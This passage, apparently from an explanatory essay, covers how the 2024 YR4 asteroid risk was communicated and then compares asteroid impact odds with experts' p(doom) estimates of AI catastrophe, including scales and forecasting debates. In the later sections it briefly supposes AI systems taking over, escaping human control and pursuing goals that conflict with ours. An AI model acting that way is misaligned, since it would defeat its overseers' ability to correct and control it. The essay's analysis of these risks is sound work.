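| Palermo value | about 1.1 | below 0 |

Asteroid 2024 YR4 had a higher impact probability than Apophis but a lower Torino level, because it was much smaller. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured it at about 60 metres, which gives it less than a hundredth of the volume of Apophis. It could have destroyed a city, while Apophis could have devastated a region. The revised wording called for public attention to 2024 YR4 at level 3, though it had not for Apophis at level 4, because the possible impact of 2024 YR4 was less than a decade away.

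The Palermo value for 2024 YR4 is also less reassuring than it looks. Griffin points out in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that it never rose above zero, so Earth was more at risk from an unknown asteroid. That conclusion depends on the standard background rate. D'Abramo's formula gives one impact by an asteroid of at least 60 metres about every 930 years, or a 0.85% chance over the time left before the possible impact. At that rate, an impact by 2024 YR4 was almost four times as likely as a background impact, and the asteroid's Palermo value would have been about 0.6.

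NASA and ESA tried to prepare people for changes in the odds. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of a miss, and to avoid speculation. The IAWN slides from a meeting on 4 February show simulations of how the probability might change with new observations. It would probably fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could exceed 20%. The notices of December 2004 had not forecast how far the odds might rise before the question was settled.

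NASA was more cautious about where the asteroid might fall and chose not to publish a map of the possible impact locations, because a map would leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would pass safely. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it to include several countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the error. Because NASA had not published a map, there was no official version to check the false one against.

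The press often called the asteroid a "city killer", as in Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid's Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025). But the article also explained why the odds could rise for an asteroid that was going to miss, and quoted an expert who was not worried. Hours after publication, the editors added a note that the probability had dropped from 3.1% to 1.5%.

Borzych found that most of the coverage was accurate and judged the episode "generally a public relations success". He based this on the accuracy of what the agencies and newspapers published, which doesn't show what readers understood. Reporters often asked why the odds kept changing. In an essay for Georgia Tech, the asteroid researcher Masatoshi Hirabayashi wrote that the public had received accurate information, but that the questions people asked him suggested this wasn't always enough for them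 to understand it.

The episode also provided evidence that slow alerts can delay useful observations. Astronomers at the observatory that had discovered 2024 YR4 didn't learn of the risk until mid-January. They then searched their archive and, on 17 January, found an image taken two days before the discovery. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, told Borzych that radar observations in the last days of December could have made the impact probability negligible almost at once. There was little chance of making them, since the asteroid only reached level 1 around 30 December, when it was already moving out of range. These delays are a good reason to alert observers sooner, but they don't by themselves show that the public needs to be told sooner.

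After an Earth impact was ruled out, asteroid 2024 YR4 could still have hit the Moon, and the probability of that rose to 4.3% by June 2025. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports further observations with the Webb telescope in February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. Before these observations, the Moon spanned the range from 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations from the best estimate of the asteroid's path, which contains about 4% of a normal distribution. The new observations cut the standard deviation to about a thirtieth of its earlier value and put the Moon about 28 standard deviations from the estimated path. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. On 5 March, IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) gave the probability of a lunar impact as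 zero.

### What is known about public understanding

No known study measured how people understood or reacted to the December 2004 notices. Claims that the notices frightened people, or that the retraction reduced their trust in astronomers, therefore rest on anecdotes. Wier and McAleavy (2026) say in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk* that research on how the public perceives impact risk is limited.

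In a survey experiment on public opinion about planetary defence, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023, *Popular Impact*) asked 2,997 people in the United States and Britain to estimate the likelihood of an asteroid impact. Those who trusted scientists less thought an impact more likely. If withdrawn warnings do erode trust, this suggests that people might become more fearful rather than stop listening, which is the usual worry. But the result is only a correlation, and the survey did not test how people respond when published odds rise and then fall sharply.

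In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to present the risk by comparing it with familiar dangers. They simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and found three impacts. Scaled to the estimated number of real asteroids at least 140 metres across, that is about one impact every 11,000 years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 155 during a 71-year lifetime. They found that such an impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. They acknowledge that this compares an event anywhere on the planet with one that happens to a single person, and they did not test whether the comparison helps people understand the odds.

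Wier and McAleavy plan to fill part of this gap by interviewing emergency managers and asteroid experts from spring 2027, then using the answers to design an online questionnaire for the public.

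## What asteroid odds can teach about estimates of AI catastrophe

People who worry about artificial intelligence often state a p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

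Some writers compare estimates of AI catastrophe with asteroid odds to argue that a few per cent chance is enough to justify action when the harm would be enormous. Others make the comparison because they want a common scale for AI risks, like the Torino scale for asteroids. The December 2004 Apophis notices also suggest that experts can publish a very uncertain number if they mark it as provisional.

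No prominent text on AI risk seems to use Apophis as an example. Nearly all refer to asteroids in general or to an imaginary one. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) comes closest. It mentions the 3% peak in the estimated impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 and lists a paper on Apophis in its references.

### Acting on a small chance

The best-known comparison comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). Tegmark imagines a large approaching asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He would expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He then cites a recent survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but says the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

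Critics soon objected to the survey figure. The organisers had contacted 4,271 researchers in 2022. Of these, 738 replied, and only 149 answered one version of the extinction question. Those who answered may have been unusually worried, although defenders of the survey saw no obvious bias in either direction.

A larger survey in 2023 partly supports Tegmark. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one of the survey's several questions on this, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". At least half of the 1,321 people who answered that question therefore said 5% or less.

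Tegmark's argument would survive that correction, since a 5% chance of extinction would also alarm people. The bigger problem is that the AI figure comes from polling researchers, while astronomers calculate impact odds. Sentry and NEODyS reached almost the same odds for Apophis because both worked from the same observations. If half of all astronomers had said 10% and the rest far less, the field would have looked for a mistake in somebody's calculation, but AI researchers who disagree have no shared calculation to check.

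In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether we would wait until 2068 to start work if an asteroid were due to hit in 2069. When to start depends on how long a solution takes, which Schweickart and Chesley also disagreed about in the case of Apophis. But Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, so his example doesn't help estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

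The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable AI risk. An obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything that someone claimed could cause a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but this answer works only if those estimates have some basis.

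Tegmark also assumes that people would respond well to an asteroid. Chevalier, an economist, checked what governments have spent, in a response to a paper by Charles Jones, which concludes that society should spend a substantial fraction of GDP on reducing AI risk. By her rough calculation, US spending on planetary defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses. Yet in one survey, only 9% of US adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. One reason for the low spending may be that each country can rely on others to pay. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that carries on developing it gains immediately. Her figures are for asteroids in general, though, and governments might spend much more to stop one known to be heading for Earth.

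Sceptics of AI catastrophe also cite asteroids. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, Poole (2025) says that asteroid strikes are among the catastrophes far more likely than AI to destroy the planet. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation at 1 in 700,000, or about 0.01% by 2100. For Poole to be right, the risk from AI would have to be well below 0.01%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, even the more sceptical group's median estimate was 0.38%, over 30 times as high.

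### Torino scales for AI

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) models a colour code for every threat to humanity on the Torino scale. The code rates whole classes of risk, so all asteroids share one colour.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant |
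| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | A supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to become a world war |

The bands are wide because experts can rarely estimate these risks more precisely. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the exact figure often matters little, since an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting would require nearly the same preparations as one with a 25% chance.

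They reached the red rating for AI without calculating a probability, and they suggest that experts could agree on red even if nobody can put a number on the risk. In another table, they put the risk from misaligned AI at 1% to 10% this century, which would be orange on the scale above, though they allow a higher colour for worse harm. The 5% median from the 2023 survey would also be orange.

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a Torino scale for AI on Science 2.0. He lists seven threats, from stock market disruption to misaligned superintelligence, and rates each for likelihood and severity over different periods. A threat to humanity's existence scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01% and 9 if it is lower, so no reduction in the estimated probability could bring its score below 9. Apophis's Torino rating, by contrast, fell from 4 to 1 and then to 0, as Howells notes. Dorigo says that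 his likelihoods are "totally arbitrary" and that nobody should use them to decide how to spend money. He hopes that arguing about them will start a discussion.

Agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe would probably help more than agreeing on colours. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a single definition, which covered any event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. An Apophis impact on a large city would also meet this definition, so the 21.5% is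 not an estimate of extinction risk.

### Whether p(doom) should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trustworthy model or personal judgement. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but nothing like AI extinction has happened before.

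Asteroid impacts are their exception, because the system is purely physical. From the thousands of small impacts they have observed, scientists can work out the background risk, which is how often large ones should occur. The calculation for Apophis had an even firmer basis because it concerned a single object whose motion obeys known laws.

Estimates of AI catastrophe have to rely on judgement, and they differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The final median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed with each other, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25% to 12%.

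A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging such estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is more accurate. Someone can therefore have an excellent record on elections and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about a very rare disaster. The outcome for Apophis couldn't confirm the 2.7% estimate either, but other astronomers could check every step of the calculation.

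Price replies that decision-makers often have nothing better than rough expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a decision. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Nobody had large statistical trials to draw on. NASA managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

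Judgement can also work for events without close precedents. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021. It reached 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. But unlike people forecasting AI extinction, those forecasters had fresh news every day and learned the answer within about ten weeks.

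Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk, but their conclusion that policymakers should ignore the estimates is less convincing, because some decisions don't need that much precision. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that even a low probability of extinction would justify large investments in AI safety research. For that decision, estimates of 0.4% and 10% lead to much the same answer. Stopping AI development would cost far more, so the difference between those estimates could matter a great deal in deciding whether to do it.

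### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking experts for more than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the others.

Belief measures the evidence that a star will come up, and it is 1/6 because you know of only one star. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. It is 4/6 because you know of only two blank sides. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much you don't know.

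To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). In an invented example, two experts both give a probability of 3%.

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
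| Expert A | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Expert B | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.9 | 0.903 | 3% |

Two experts might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, one with strong evidence that it won't happen and the other with little evidence either way and no grounds to rule it out. A minister who hears only "3%" can't tell whether the estimate rests on strong evidence or on very little.

The method can also show where people disagree. In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe.

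Combining experts' estimates is harder. If one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident, their combined belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on which formula the analyst uses and how they treat the remaining 85% and 80%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

He also argues that probability is better suited to describing randomness than ignorance, but the Apophis case complicates this. Whether the asteroid would hit was not random, and the 2.7% reflected only what astronomers didn't know about its orbit. The probability was still useful because they knew roughly how large their measurement errors were. AI forecasters have no comparable way to estimate their own errors.

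### Two estimates of about 3%

Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of AI risk close to the peak impact probability for Apophis. The April 2026 version of their paper, first released in 2025, uses a March 2026 forecast in which Metaculus users gave a mean 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that.

| | Apophis | AI |
|---|---|---|
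| Estimate | 2.7%, on 27 December 2004 | About 3 percentage points, in March 2026 |
| Source | Orbits fitted to 176 observations | Forecasts by Metaculus users |
| Independent check | A second system gave 1 in 38 | Other people's forecasts, which vary widely |
| Event | Impact on 13 April 2029 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Decisive evidence | Older images, found the same day | None expected by a known date |
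| Effect of human action | Not included | Included, but hard to separate out |
| Harm | Regional disaster | The death of everyone or nearly everyone |

The AI figure depends heavily on who answers. When organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. Metaculus forecasts may underestimate the risk. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasters there can safely predict survival, because nobody will care about their scores if everyone dies.

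Language models agree with each other much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak confirmation, since the models learned from much of the same text, very likely including people's published estimates. Sentry and NEODyS also shared data, but their data came from telescopes, and radar later exposed an error in it.

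An asteroid impact is also easier to define than an AI catastrophe. Anyone will be able to tell whether Apophis hits Earth on 13 April 2029. It would be harder to say whether AI had caused a catastrophe if, for example, a person used it to design a virus.

Astronomers could call the 2.7% provisional because decisive evidence was on its way. AI forecasters can't promise similar evidence. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into the chances that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it can't correct its goals if they later go wrong. If each chance is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Learning for certain that such AI will arrive would double that to about 38% and leave the other three questions open. Calling an AI estimate provisional could therefore mislead people into expecting an answer soon.

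A more useful label would identify who made the estimate, the event and period it covers, and the evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Without these details, the public can easily misunderstand the number. People inside an AI company may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios observes, while outsiders hear a safety warning, like one from Boeing's head of safety before take-off.

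Human action also affects the two estimates differently. The 2.7% was the chance that Apophis would hit if nobody intervened, so governments could use it to decide whether to intervene. AI has no obvious "no action" case to estimate. It exists only because people build it, and companies make it safer partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A low forecast might mean that AI is safe or that forecasters expect governments to step in. In the second case, it would be a mistake to cite the forecast as a reason for doing nothing. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for estimates with and without extra safeguards.

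Human extinction would kill so many more people than an Apophis impact that the difference can outweigh the weaknesses of the AI estimate. If an impact killed 5 million people, a 2.7% chance of it would mean 135,000 expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths. Even if the AI estimate were a thousand times too high, the corrected figure would be 240,000, still more than for the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of calculation because when the possible harm is that large, almost any guess can seem to justify drastic action.
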